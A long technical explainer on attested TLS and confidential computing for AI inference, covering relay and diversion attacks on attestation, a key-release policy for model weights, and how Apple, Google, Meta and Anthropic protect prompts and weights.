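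NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists physical access, transient execution attacks and side channels as ways to extract the key. An attacker may not need any of these. Sardar points out that someone may have supplied the key to the VM from outside, leaving a copy elsewhere, or a bug in the VM's software may leak it. Sardar and colleagues add that the key may be predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, and OpenSSL, a common TLS library, can use the processor's random numbers to seed its own generator. The researchers don't claim that this has exposed a key in any attested TLS product.

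Miladinovic and colleagues reply that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE. This is a fair defence of Cocos AI, which makes a new key for each connection, so an attacker has to extract it during the handshake. An attacker who can read keys from the VM's memory may also be able to read the weights key after it arrives, whatever the evidence contains. A better binding therefore protects the owner mainly when the TLS key leaks in some other way, or when an attacker can extract a signing key but not much else. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM, which suggests that the second case is realistic.

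The relay works the same way against layered and composite attesters because the attacker does not alter or forge any part of the evidence. In delegated CCA, the client must also check the link between the two tokens, but relayed evidence passes that check too. The published vulnerability concerns TDX and SEV-SNP because those are the platforms Cocos AI supports. A CCA product that put the same value in the Realm nonce would have the same weakness.

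### Diversion attacks

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, an earlier paper by Sardar, Mariam Moustafa and Tuomas Aura (AsiaCCS 2026), describes diversion attacks on attestation before and during the handshake. As SC Media UK explains, an attacker redirects a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine. The client doesn't notice because it checks which software is running, not which machine is running it.

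An attacker could run the owner's approved VM image on a TDX server at home, with an interposer on its memory bus. If the attacker can redirect the owner's connection to that server, the evidence is genuine and the connection ends in the machine that produced it, so even a level 3 binding would pass. Sardar's earlier analysis found the same gap in the evidence itself, since neither TDX nor CCA evidence satisfied his authentication property.

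To prevent diversion, the client needs a separate way to check that it has reached the right machine. It can use an ordinary certificate that names the service, if the attacker doesn't have the certificate's private key. Cocos AI's older design usually lacked this protection, because it turned off standard certificate checks and accepted certificates the VM had signed itself. The client can also compare the chip's identifier with a list from the data centre's operator, as in TEE Anchor or Intel's ownership endorsements. These schemes need a way for the client to get the legitimate identifiers, an issue that Sardar and colleagues repeat from the IETF's discussions.

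Diversion and relay attacks are independent. The relay analysis started from a model in which the researchers had already fixed diversion, and relay attacks still worked.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected products

The researchers told the first vendor about the relay on 7 October 2025 and the IETF in January 2026. CVE-2026-33697, published on 26 March, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. According to NVD, a complete redesign in version 0.7.0 did not fix the problem. The vulnerability's severity score is 7.5 out of 10. The breakdown in OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists a local attack vector, high attack complexity, and high impact on confidentiality and integrity.

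By September, Sardar and colleagues gave this picture of the products they had examined:

| Product | Status |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw; moved to a new design in version 0.9.0 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium project | Declared vulnerable on 17 July and archived on 22 July |
| Privasys | Archived its old design and moved to attestation after the handshake on 4 September |
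| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory on 29 July; still vulnerable, by the researchers' analysis |
| Meta's Private Processing | Still vulnerable, by the researchers' analysis |

The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without using formal methods and had not found the relay. This suggests that an owner should ask a vendor whether anyone has modelled its protocol as well as audited its code.

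Sardar and colleagues list 14 published advisories and vulnerability records and expect 26 more, whose scores are preliminary. The 14 records cover fewer separate flaws, because three describe the original Cocos AI flaw in different databases and five describe one Privasys flaw in five pieces of software. The most severe record concerns Contrast, whose policies failed to detect some substituted software images. That failure could occur regardless of when attestation took place.

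They also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The relay scored 7.5 and BadRAM 5.3. But TEE.fail has no score, so the comparison leaves out the attack that probably matters most to someone who doesn't trust the host.

### Attesting after the handshake

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from another confidential computing vendor, describes the relay as a timing problem, not a break in the hardware. During the handshake, the VM sends its evidence before the keys for application data exist. Those keys depend on every message up to the server's Finished, including the one that carries the evidence. Evidence tied to those keys would have to contain a value calculated from itself, so level 3 seems out of reach during the handshake.

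After the handshake, all the keys exist. Cocos AI's new design, which Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe, works like this:

1. The client and the VM complete a TLS 1.3 handshake.
2. The client sends a nonce *n* over the connection.
3. The VM uses the ordinary TLS exporter to calculate *e*, a value that depends on *n* and on the connection's secrets.
4. The VM requests evidence containing Hash(public key ‖ *e*) and sends it to the client.
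5. The client calculates *e* from its own side of the connection and checks the hash.

A relaying host has one connection to the client and another to the VM, with different secrets. The VM calculates *e* from its connection with the host, so the client's check fails, even if the host has stolen the certificate's private key. The host has the value the client expects, so the VM's software must not accept *e* from outside the VM. The measurements must therefore cover the software that calculates *e*.

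An owner with GPUs has to fit two bindings into the same 64 bytes. The VM could extend its hash of the GPU reports to cover the public key and *e*,

REPORTDATA = SHA512(public key ‖ *e* ‖ *R*₁ ‖ … ‖ *R*₈)

so that one hash ties the CPU's quote to the connection and to the reports.

Oina and Miladinovic classify their new binding as level 2. They describe it as attestation during the handshake, although their message diagram shows the evidence coming after it. In TLS 1.3, the ordinary exporter depends on the same messages as the keys for application data, so the binding may reach a higher level than they claim. Their company's earlier roadmap included a formal analysis of any new binding before deployment, but their announcement doesn't report one.

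Even a sound formula works only if the software enforces it. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each scored 9.1. One describes evidence matched to the wrong session on TDX, and the other describes a verifier that could accept SEV-SNP evidence with the binding field empty or missing. Their titles refer to attestation during the handshake, so the advisories may concern only the old design. An owner can test for the second flaw by sending the client evidence with 64 zero bytes in the binding field and checking that the client rejects it.

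### The dispute in the IETF

The IETF set up the SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group to standardise attested TLS. According to Sardar, it is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. The group has proposals for attestation both during and after the handshake.

*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) succeeds the withdrawn proposal and still proposes attestation during the handshake. It uses a new binding value and adds a way to attest again later on the same connection.

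Attesting during the handshake is attractive mainly because the client can judge the VM before sending any application data. Miladinovic and colleagues object that if attestation happens after the handshake, some data would flow before it finished. Sardar and colleagues answer that a client can attest immediately after the handshake. This answer is convincing for a program whose only job is to release one key, because the program can wait to send anything secret until the evidence passes. It is less convincing for existing software that starts sending data as soon as TLS is ready.

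Sardar and colleagues also object that the new binding value still contains no shared secret, so in their view it doesn't stop relays. They add that a long connection needs fresh evidence from time to time, which a handshake at the start can't provide. If the draft relies on later attestation to stop relays and supply fresh evidence, they see no reason to keep attestation in the handshake as well. They have proposed a repair that changes the CertificateVerify message and reaches level 2, but they recommend moving to attestation after the handshake.

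Sardar co-wrote the competing draft, so he is not a neutral judge. In March, he and Tirumaleswar Reddy of Nokia asked the group to adopt it, according to slides from the IETF (2026). Reddy is also a co-author of the draft by Sheffer and colleagues. Sardar reported no known attacks on attestation after the handshake, but the formal analysis of his draft still needed work at the time.

The group was far from a decision in March. Other IETF slides show that its chairs had recorded the initial proposal for attestation during the handshake as out of scope. In a poll recorded in the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, 7 participants had read the latest revision of that proposal and 19 had not. In July, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposed common terms for when evidence arrives and how it is bound to a connection.

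### TLSLatch and PRA-TLS

Attesting after the handshake usually means changing the application or its TLS library. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, avoid this with TLSLatch, which works from outside both. They start from two ways for an attacker to read a client's data while relaying it to the genuine service:

- service's credential + access to a TEE that the client would accept → success
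- service's credential + copy of the secret that the evidence vouches for → success

The first resembles diversion and the second a relay with a stolen key. If a design uses one key both to identify the service and to receive the evidence's endorsement, stealing that key satisfies both conditions of the second route at once. TLSLatch keeps the two apart by tying the evidence to the VM's key share for the current connection:

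*b* = H(role, group, *g*ʸ)

Here "role" marks the share as the server's, and "group" identifies the arithmetic in use. In the toy example, the evidence would be tied to the number 10, so a host that sent 11 would fail the check. A host that forwarded the 10 could not calculate the shared secret, because it would not know *y*.

A program in the VM watches for outgoing ServerHello messages, confirms that each comes from an active local connection, and requests evidence for its key share. Another program on the client's machine lets the ClientHello through and holds everything else until the evidence passes. It then stops intervening, and TLS continues as normal.

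Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a Hygon CSV confidential VM, with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. It added 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds to a 1-kilobyte request and 0.4% to 4.6% to the total time of a 64-megabyte transfer. Generating the evidence took 3.369 milliseconds, which limited the test system to about 271 requests a second, against roughly 3,000 for plain TLS. A batch mode reached 94.1% of the speed of plain TLS, but the client sent its data more than four seconds before the check finished. That may suit a stream of low-value requests, but an owner releasing a weights key needs the slower mode.

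TLSLatch has a written security argument instead of a ProVerif analysis, and nobody has measured it on TDX or CCA. The argument depends on *y* never leaving the VM. The binding formula contains no nonce from the client, so an attacker who had copied an old *y* and also held the service's certificate key could presumably reuse the evidence recorded with it. Because *g*ʸ is public, TLSLatch does not meet Sardar and colleagues' requirement that the binding include a shared secret. Gu and colleagues argue that a public value is enough if the evidence shows that it came from inside the VM.

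*PRA-TLS*, from October, addresses a different relay attack. It attests an ordinary application that calls an SGX enclave, and its same-machine test stops that application from using evidence from another computer. Its formal proof assumes the TLS connection is secure, so it doesn't cover the attack in CVE-2026-33697. The enclave's quote contains a hash of the certificate's public key, which suggests that leaking the private key would cause the same problem as in Cocos AI's old design.

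PRA-TLS is also much slower. A connection took a median of 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 for plain TLS on the same equipment. Generating a 3,072-bit RSA key took about 171 milliseconds of that, so a different type of key would save some time, but most of the delay would remain. A 1.3-second delay would be a nuisance for a busy service but hardly matters to an owner who releases one key each time a server starts.

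## Deciding whether to release model weights or prompts

After every check has passed, the model owner still has to decide whether to send the weights key. A phone user faces a similar decision when an app sends private messages to a language model in a data centre. The model owner chooses the software that will handle the secret, but the phone user has to accept software from the company they want protection from.

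### The model owner and the user

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes three parties to an AI service: the model owner, the data owner who supplies the prompts, and the service provider who runs the hardware. A system can protect the model, the data, or both, but each needs its own design.

| | Model owner | User |
|---|---|---|
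| Secret | Weights | Prompts and replies |
| Main fear | The hosting company copies the weights | The model's operator reads or keeps the prompts |
| Who chooses the software in the VM | The owner | Usually the operator |
| Source of reference values | The owner's own build | A public log or an auditor |
| What the software must do | Send decrypted weights only to the GPUs | Use the prompts only to answer them, then delete them |
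| What makes the decision | A key server, each time a VM starts | An app, in each session |

The model owner built the approved image and so knows what it does, but the user's app has only a hash. Even flawless evidence from the operator's VM would show only that the VM loaded the program with that hash. The program might still save every prompt to disk.

A user who loses confidence in a service can stop sending prompts, so only past conversations are at risk, but a model owner who released the key to the wrong machine has lost the whole model.

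### One VM with two secrets

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to the model on the rented server without letting the model owner or the hosting company read them. The model owner doesn't want the hospital or the hosting company to copy the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that loads a model, runs it and returns the output. The program contains no weights or keys, so all the parties can read its source code. The exchange could then work like this:

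1. The owner and the hospital each review the source code and agree on the measurement of the image.
2. The VM starts without either party's secret.
3. The owner's key server checks the VM's evidence and releases the weights key.
4. The hospital's program checks evidence from the same VM, which includes a public key that the VM has just generated. It encrypts the records so that only the VM can decrypt them.
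5. The VM runs the model and encrypts the reply for the hospital.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls for "mutual" attestation in this situation, although one VM attests to both parties and they attest nothing to each other. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, points out that a thief must break the same protections that secure users' prompts to steal the weights. But a single flaw in the VM can expose both.

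The weights file could also undermine the hospital's checks. The hospital never sees inside it, and the owner could have hidden a program there if the file format allows it, as Python's pickle format does. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), an audit of Meta's system for running AI on private messages, found that the servers loaded models from pickle files. Meta now loads every model in a format that can hold only weights. The model can stay secret without undermining the hospital's checks only if the VM treats the file purely as numbers.

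### From a hash to a judgement about code

If nobody has examined an image, a matching measurement shows only that the VM loaded the same unknown bytes as before. To learn more, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the image came from it.

A reproducible build does the second part, because anyone who builds the same source gets exactly the same bytes. The hospital can build the image itself and compare hashes. Even a timestamp in a file can break this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three usual stages: compiling the program, building a container image and packaging it for the TEE. All three have to be reproducible. Otherwise, whoever controls the build can add something that isn't in the source, and the other parties have no simple way to notice.

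Reviewers can also use tools that compare a compiled program with its source, but this takes more work and judgement. The build tools need checking as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that a build for Intel's SGX downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

Full reproducibility is still uncommon. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says Meta has made progress but full reproducibility "remains challenging". Cohere, which sells access to language models, describes its VM image as reproducible and its build process as open source, but its *Security Model* notes that some of the hardware vendor's low-level firmware is closed.

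Software changes often, so a fixed list of hashes in a user's app soon goes out of date. The operator can instead sign each new reference value, and the app can accept any hash with a valid signature. The signature shows who approved the image, but it doesn't stop the operator from approving a special image that records one person's prompts.

A transparency log makes that harder to hide. It is a public list that the operator can add to but not edit, and the app refuses any image that isn't on it. Many logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into one root. With four entries,

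root = H(H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄))

To prove that *h*₃ is in the log, the log's operator supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). The app calculates the root from these and *h*₃, then compares it with the signed root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. Anyone who has kept an old root can demand proof that the current log extends the old one, so the operator can't remove an entry undetected.

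Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes a "simple log" without a Merkle tree. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare numbers, timestamps and signs each entry. Users therefore rely on Cloudflare to maintain the list honestly, or on outsiders who save their own copies.

A log also doesn't mean anybody has read the code. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, so an image may handle prompts for weeks before outsiders can examine it. Meta may hold back an image for a similar time if it contains a supplier's unannounced security fix. Meta's base VM images expire within weeks, so such an image could go out of use before any outsider sees it, though the log would still prove that Meta had used it.

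Inspection is also slow. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its private AI service, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) puts the total effort at 100 person-days. Meta releases a new base image every week, and nobody could repeat a review of that size for each release, so reviewers have to concentrate on what changed.

### Inputs that the measurement leaves out

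Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system before its launch, eight of them high-severity. Two of the problems show how an approved image can run an attacker's code or expose its memory while its attestation evidence stays valid.

In one case, the VM read a configuration file after the hardware had measured the image. The file could set LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that makes a program load an extra library before any others. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to load a library that copied every message. Meta now restricts the characters in these settings and rejects dangerous ones by name.

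The other vulnerability involved ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplied these tables and the measurement didn't cover them, so a malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device and the VM would have given that device access to its memory. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that verifies the tables.

A reviewer therefore needs a list of everything the VM reads after it is measured, and the check the VM applies to each item. Trail of Bits also recommends negative testing, which means feeding the system bad inputs to confirm that it rejects them. By launch, Meta had fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and chosen to leave eight minor ones.

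The verifier's code needs the same scrutiny, since a bug there can make the verifier accept bad evidence. *TrustMee* runs the verification code for each kind of hardware in a sandbox and includes that code's hash in the signed result. The relying party can then require a particular version of the code, just as it requires a particular VM image.

### A release policy for the weights key

Suppose the rented server uses TDX, and the model owner runs both the verifier and the key server on its own machines. The table below gives one possible policy. The key server works through it in order and stops at the first failure. "Retry" means it requests new evidence. "Hold" means it waits for a person to investigate. "Refuse" means it ends the attempt and raises an alarm, because the failure suggests tampering.

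| | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner has scheduled a VM start on this server | Refuse |
| 2 | The verifier's signature on the result is valid | Refuse |
| 3 | The result is less than five minutes old | Retry with a new nonce, at most three times, then hold |
| 4 | The evidence contains the right nonce and is tied to this connection | Refuse |
| 5 | The CPU's certificates lead to Intel's root, and Intel has revoked none of them | Refuse, and stop using the machine |
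| 6 | The CPU's identifier is on the owner's list of approved machines | Hold, and ask the hosting company whether it replaced the server |
| 7 | Debug mode is off and the other security settings are correct | Refuse |
| 8 | The CPU's firmware and the TDX module have all current fixes | Hold until the hosting company updates them, then start a new VM |
| 9 | MRTD and the runtime registers match an image on the approved list | Refuse |
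| 10 | There are exactly eight valid GPU reports, with eight different identifiers, tied to this VM | Refuse |
| 11 | Each GPU has firmware that the owner has approved | Hold until the owner approves the version or the hosting company changes it |
| 12 | The eight identifiers match the owner's records | Hold, and confirm the replacement with the hosting company |
| 13 | The key server has saved a record of the decision | Hold |

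If every check passes, the key server encrypts the weights key with the VM's public key and sends it once. A person should review any second request from the same VM, since the VM should need the key only when it starts. For Arm CCA, the owner would replace the Intel-specific checks with checks of the platform key's endorsement, the "secured" lifecycle state and the firmware measurements against an approved list.

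An expired result usually has a harmless cause, such as a slow network or a busy verifier, so the key server can try again automatically. It should never accept the expired result, because the firmware or Intel's revocation list may have changed since the verifier signed it.

A person should review any changed GPU, even if its own evidence is perfect, because the owner's records no longer describe the server and a genuine GPU could have come from anywhere. The hosting company may have a good reason for the replacement, such as a hardware failure. After confirming the replacement, the owner should update the records and start a fresh VM so that all eight GPUs are checked together.

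After a firmware update is released, a machine can fail verification because its old firmware lacks a fix or because its new firmware is not yet on the owner's list. Meta builds the allowed versions of its GPUs' boot firmware into the VM's checks, and the VM shuts down if a GPU fails them.

Under the policy above, a routine firmware update on a Friday could keep the model offline until somebody at the owner's company responds. An owner could let two senior people jointly approve an exception to the checks that lead to a hold, but should allow no exception where the policy's outcome is "refuse".

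### Recording and withdrawing a key

The record of each release should contain the time, the versions of the key and policy, the measurements, and the identifiers of the CPU and GPUs. It should also include the original evidence, so the owner can check it again if somebody later finds a flaw in the verifier. When Intel announces a vulnerability, the owner can search the records for every VM that received the key on an affected machine.

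Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service. For a particularly risky model, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a VM needs the key. They compare three places to run it:

- **The hosting company's own key service** is the most convenient option. But anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights, and the hosting company may be able to do so as well.
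- **A server under the owner's control** avoids that problem. The owner has to build it securely, verify evidence correctly and protect its network connection.
- **A key service inside the TEE** keeps the key from ever leaving. This is hard to build, because some confidential VMs have no lasting storage of their own.

The second option seems best for an owner who mainly fears the hosting company. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a RAND report effectively requires the third option for models whose theft would be most dangerous. RAND also requires a TEE protected against physical attacks. After TEE.fail, a TDX server in somebody else's building does not appear to meet that requirement.

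The owner withdraws a key by stopping future releases. The owner should remove an image from the approved list as soon as anyone finds a serious flaw in it. Otherwise an attacker can start the flawed image, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

The owner cannot take back a key after releasing it. The VM needs the weights key only until it has decrypted the weights, so it can keep running the model after the owner has deleted every other copy of the key. If an attacker has copied the 32-byte key, the owner cannot erase that copy remotely.

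Many systems encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second, which stays in the key service. Changing the second key is quick because it doesn't require re-encrypting the weights. But a VM that has already received the first key can still decrypt the weights without the second.

Re-encrypting the weights with a new key also has limited value, because a thief who has the old key and an old encrypted copy can still decrypt that copy. It helps only if the thief never got the old file, or if the owner has trained a new version of the model. Even the encrypted file is therefore worth protecting, since a thief could store it for years in the hope of getting the key later.

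The owner could also program the VM to request new approval every day and erase the weights if approval is not granted. This would stop an uncompromised VM from keeping the weights on a machine that has become unsafe. However, an attacker who controls the VM's software could skip the deletion.

A user's app can stop trusting an image faster, because it decides again in each session. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. But the server supplies the list to the app, so a malicious operator could presumably keep presenting the previous list for most of a day.

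### What can still leak

An attacker may exploit a bug in the approved serving software after launch, and even heavily reviewed systems have bugs. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal, a bug that gives access to files outside the intended folder, in Apple's private AI service. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that the bug let an attacker write files with the highest privileges and redirect diagnostic data.

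Side channels reveal a secret through something other than its content, such as timing or size. AMD's protections don't cover some attacks based on how a program uses the processor's cache, so Meta must defend against them in its own software. Encryption also leaves the length of a message visible. If a model answers "safe" to some messages and "needs review" to others, anyone who can see the size of the encrypted answer can tell which answer it gave. Meta says it hides the size of traffic to the models that classify messages. Trail of Bits listed the visible size of the language model's output as a separate problem.

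Anderson and colleagues found a similar timing problem at Google, where an attacker might be able to identify users by comparing when messages enter and leave the relay that hides their addresses. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users makes the comparison difficult.

Attestation doesn't show whether people with permission to change the system are using that permission honestly. In the running example, an employee who can add a measurement to the approved list could approve an image that sends the weights elsewhere. The evidence would correctly show that the VM had loaded an approved image. Requiring two people to approve each image helps. So does removing remote access to running VMs, which Apple and Meta both say they have done. Meta's operators can still request a limited set of diagnostic data, and the VM restricts how often they can make some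 of these requests.

A customer can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, by sending it many prompts and training another model on the replies. The attestation evidence stays valid throughout, because the VM is doing what the owner approved.

A limit on outgoing data hinders theft of the weights far more than theft of the replies. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* suggests such a limit for servers that hold decrypted weights. If the rented server could send only 100 kilobytes a second, copying the 400-gigabyte model would take about 46 days, which would give the owner time to notice. But the server could still send roughly 25,000 tokens of English text a second, so the limit would barely slow down someone who only wanted the replies.

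Stopping that customer requires limiting each account and watching for suspicious patterns, which conflicts with protecting users' privacy. An operator who can't read prompts can't check them for signs of copying. Apple and Meta also hide which user sent a request, though Meta can still restrict volume without identifying anyone because its anonymous credentials work only a limited number of times. Anthropic also suggests requiring approval from a safety classifier before the model runs. If the classifier ran inside the TEE, it could examine prompts that the operator can't see.

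### The cost in speed

Performance is rarely a good reason to refuse confidential computing on recent hardware. Based on NVIDIA's tests on a B300 system, an owner who needs 100 ordinary servers would need about 101 to 108 confidential ones. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so the owner should test its own model before buying.

Google Cloud measured a larger slowdown for training on CPUs alone. Compared with an older machine, a newer one trained a model 4.54 times as fast without TDX and 4.14 times as fast with it, so TDX made the job take about 10% longer. That workload used no GPUs, so the result is weak evidence about the rented server's slowdown.

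### Apple Private Cloud Compute

Apple's service, introduced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The original version runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Each server has a Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor that holds its keys. The user's device verifies the server's certificate and measurements, and encrypts the request only for servers whose software is in Apple's public log.

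Outsiders can examine the software image of every production release and run it on a Mac with Apple's research tools. Apple also publishes some of the source code. For the hardware, users depend more on Apple's account of its supply chain, although an outside observer monitors part of the process. Ernst & Young has examined Apple's controls over how it sets up the servers, according to Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026).

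In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. This version resembles the rented server. It uses Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple devices will accept only software that Apple has approved.

Apple includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base instead of relying on TDX alone to keep out the host. It does this partly because of side channels, and it promises to publish both for inspection. This gives up the smaller trusted computing base that a confidential VM normally offers. The choice is sensible for a company with Apple's bargaining power, but few customers could ask a hosting company to open its host software.

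For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. A thief with a stolen Intel key would also need to defeat a second vendor's chip. A public ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections over the summer and that more technical detail would follow later in the year.

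### Google Private AI Compute

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models for phone features. AMD's SEV-SNP protects the servers that receive and route requests. The models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in a hardened system.

Google verifies its own evidence. According to Anderson and colleagues, an internal system called Borg Prime checks that each server is genuine and running approved software. Another system then lets the approved server use a private key. The user's phone has the matching public key built in, so the user relies on Google to check the server properly.

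NCC Group concluded that this gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose user data. It considered this unavoidable because whoever makes the AI chips could build in a way to extract data. That is true of Apple's chips too. But the phone could check more than it does. Publicly checkable evidence would make it harder for Google to change the software secretly, even if users still had to trust the chips.

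In November 2025, outsiders could read NCC Group's summary of its review and see the hashes of Google's programs in a public ledger. The hashes show that a program has changed, but not how. The review excluded the underlying AMD platform and the phone apps. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

A new memory feature would also give an attacker user data to steal between sessions. Google originally said that the service discarded a user's data at the end of each session, so an attacker couldn't access past data. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a memory that persists and works across a user's devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the feature as a plan.

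### Meta Private Processing

Meta uses its service for WhatsApp features such as message summaries. AMD's security processor signs evidence about the confidential VM, and software in the VM checks NVIDIA's evidence about the GPU. The WhatsApp app then verifies the result itself. It has AMD's root key, Cloudflare's public key and the minimum firmware versions built in.

The app checks AMD's signature, the nonce, the public key for the connection, the software's entry in Cloudflare's log and the list of withdrawn software. Researchers still considered the connection vulnerable to a relay attack in September 2026. Meta also began logging the identities of its approved CPUs after Trail of Bits found that any AMD machine with the right software would have passed.

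Eligible researchers can get the programs, but Meta keeps the models and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) private. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), on an earlier review, says Cloudflare logs the prompts' hashes, so outsiders can see when the instructions change without reading them.

The private instructions matter most for web search. For each prompt, the model can write up to five search queries of up to 100 characters each, and the VM sends them unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers. Up to 500 characters based on a private conversation can therefore leave the TEE with each prompt. Users can see the exact queries and turn web search off, but researchers can't read the instructions that tell the model what to leave out of a query.

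### Anthropic's work on confidential inference

Of the four designs, only Anthropic's focuses on protecting weights as well as prompts. It is also the least developed. In June 2025, Anthropic called it early research and said it was too soon to tell what products might follow.

A small program called the loader decrypts the weights and sends them to the AI chips. The rest of the serving software stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often without a new security review. The loader runs only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, and several engineers must review the code before the system signs it.

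A TPM measures the loader as it starts, and Anthropic's key server checks the evidence before it releases a key. Because some AI chips lacked suitable protection, Anthropic said it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor. The model owner in the running example wants protection from cloud providers, so this design would not be enough.

Outsiders can read the published design but cannot check a running system. Anthropic is exploring key servers that other organisations would run, with each organisation reviewing the code itself. A customer could then refuse to release a key for its data even if Anthropic had approved the software.

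| System | Who attests | Who verifies | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, own chips | Server's Secure Enclave | User's device | Log, every production image, some source code |
| Apple, on Google Cloud | At least two independent roots of trust for sensitive components | User's device accepts only software that Apple approved | Apple promises all programs, the hardware ledger and access to test servers |
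| Google | AMD processors and Google's Titan chips | Google's internal systems | Hashes of programs and a summary of an outside review |
| Meta | AMD processor; NVIDIA GPU to the VM | WhatsApp app; VM for the GPU | Log, and programs for eligible researchers; not models or system prompts |
| Anthropic (research) | TPM | Anthropic's key server | Published design only |

According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the company's encrypted service instead uses Intel's verification service to appraise the evidence, so the check doesn't depend on Cohere's own systems.

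Apple and Meta have the user's device do the checking, but they also supply the software it uses. A malicious WhatsApp update could skip every check and still display the usual privacy notice. Meta partly addresses this by letting users export a report containing the attestation evidence, the certificates and Cloudflare's signature, so that someone else can verify it with different software. The report is off by default, and it can reveal a problem only after the app has sent the prompt.
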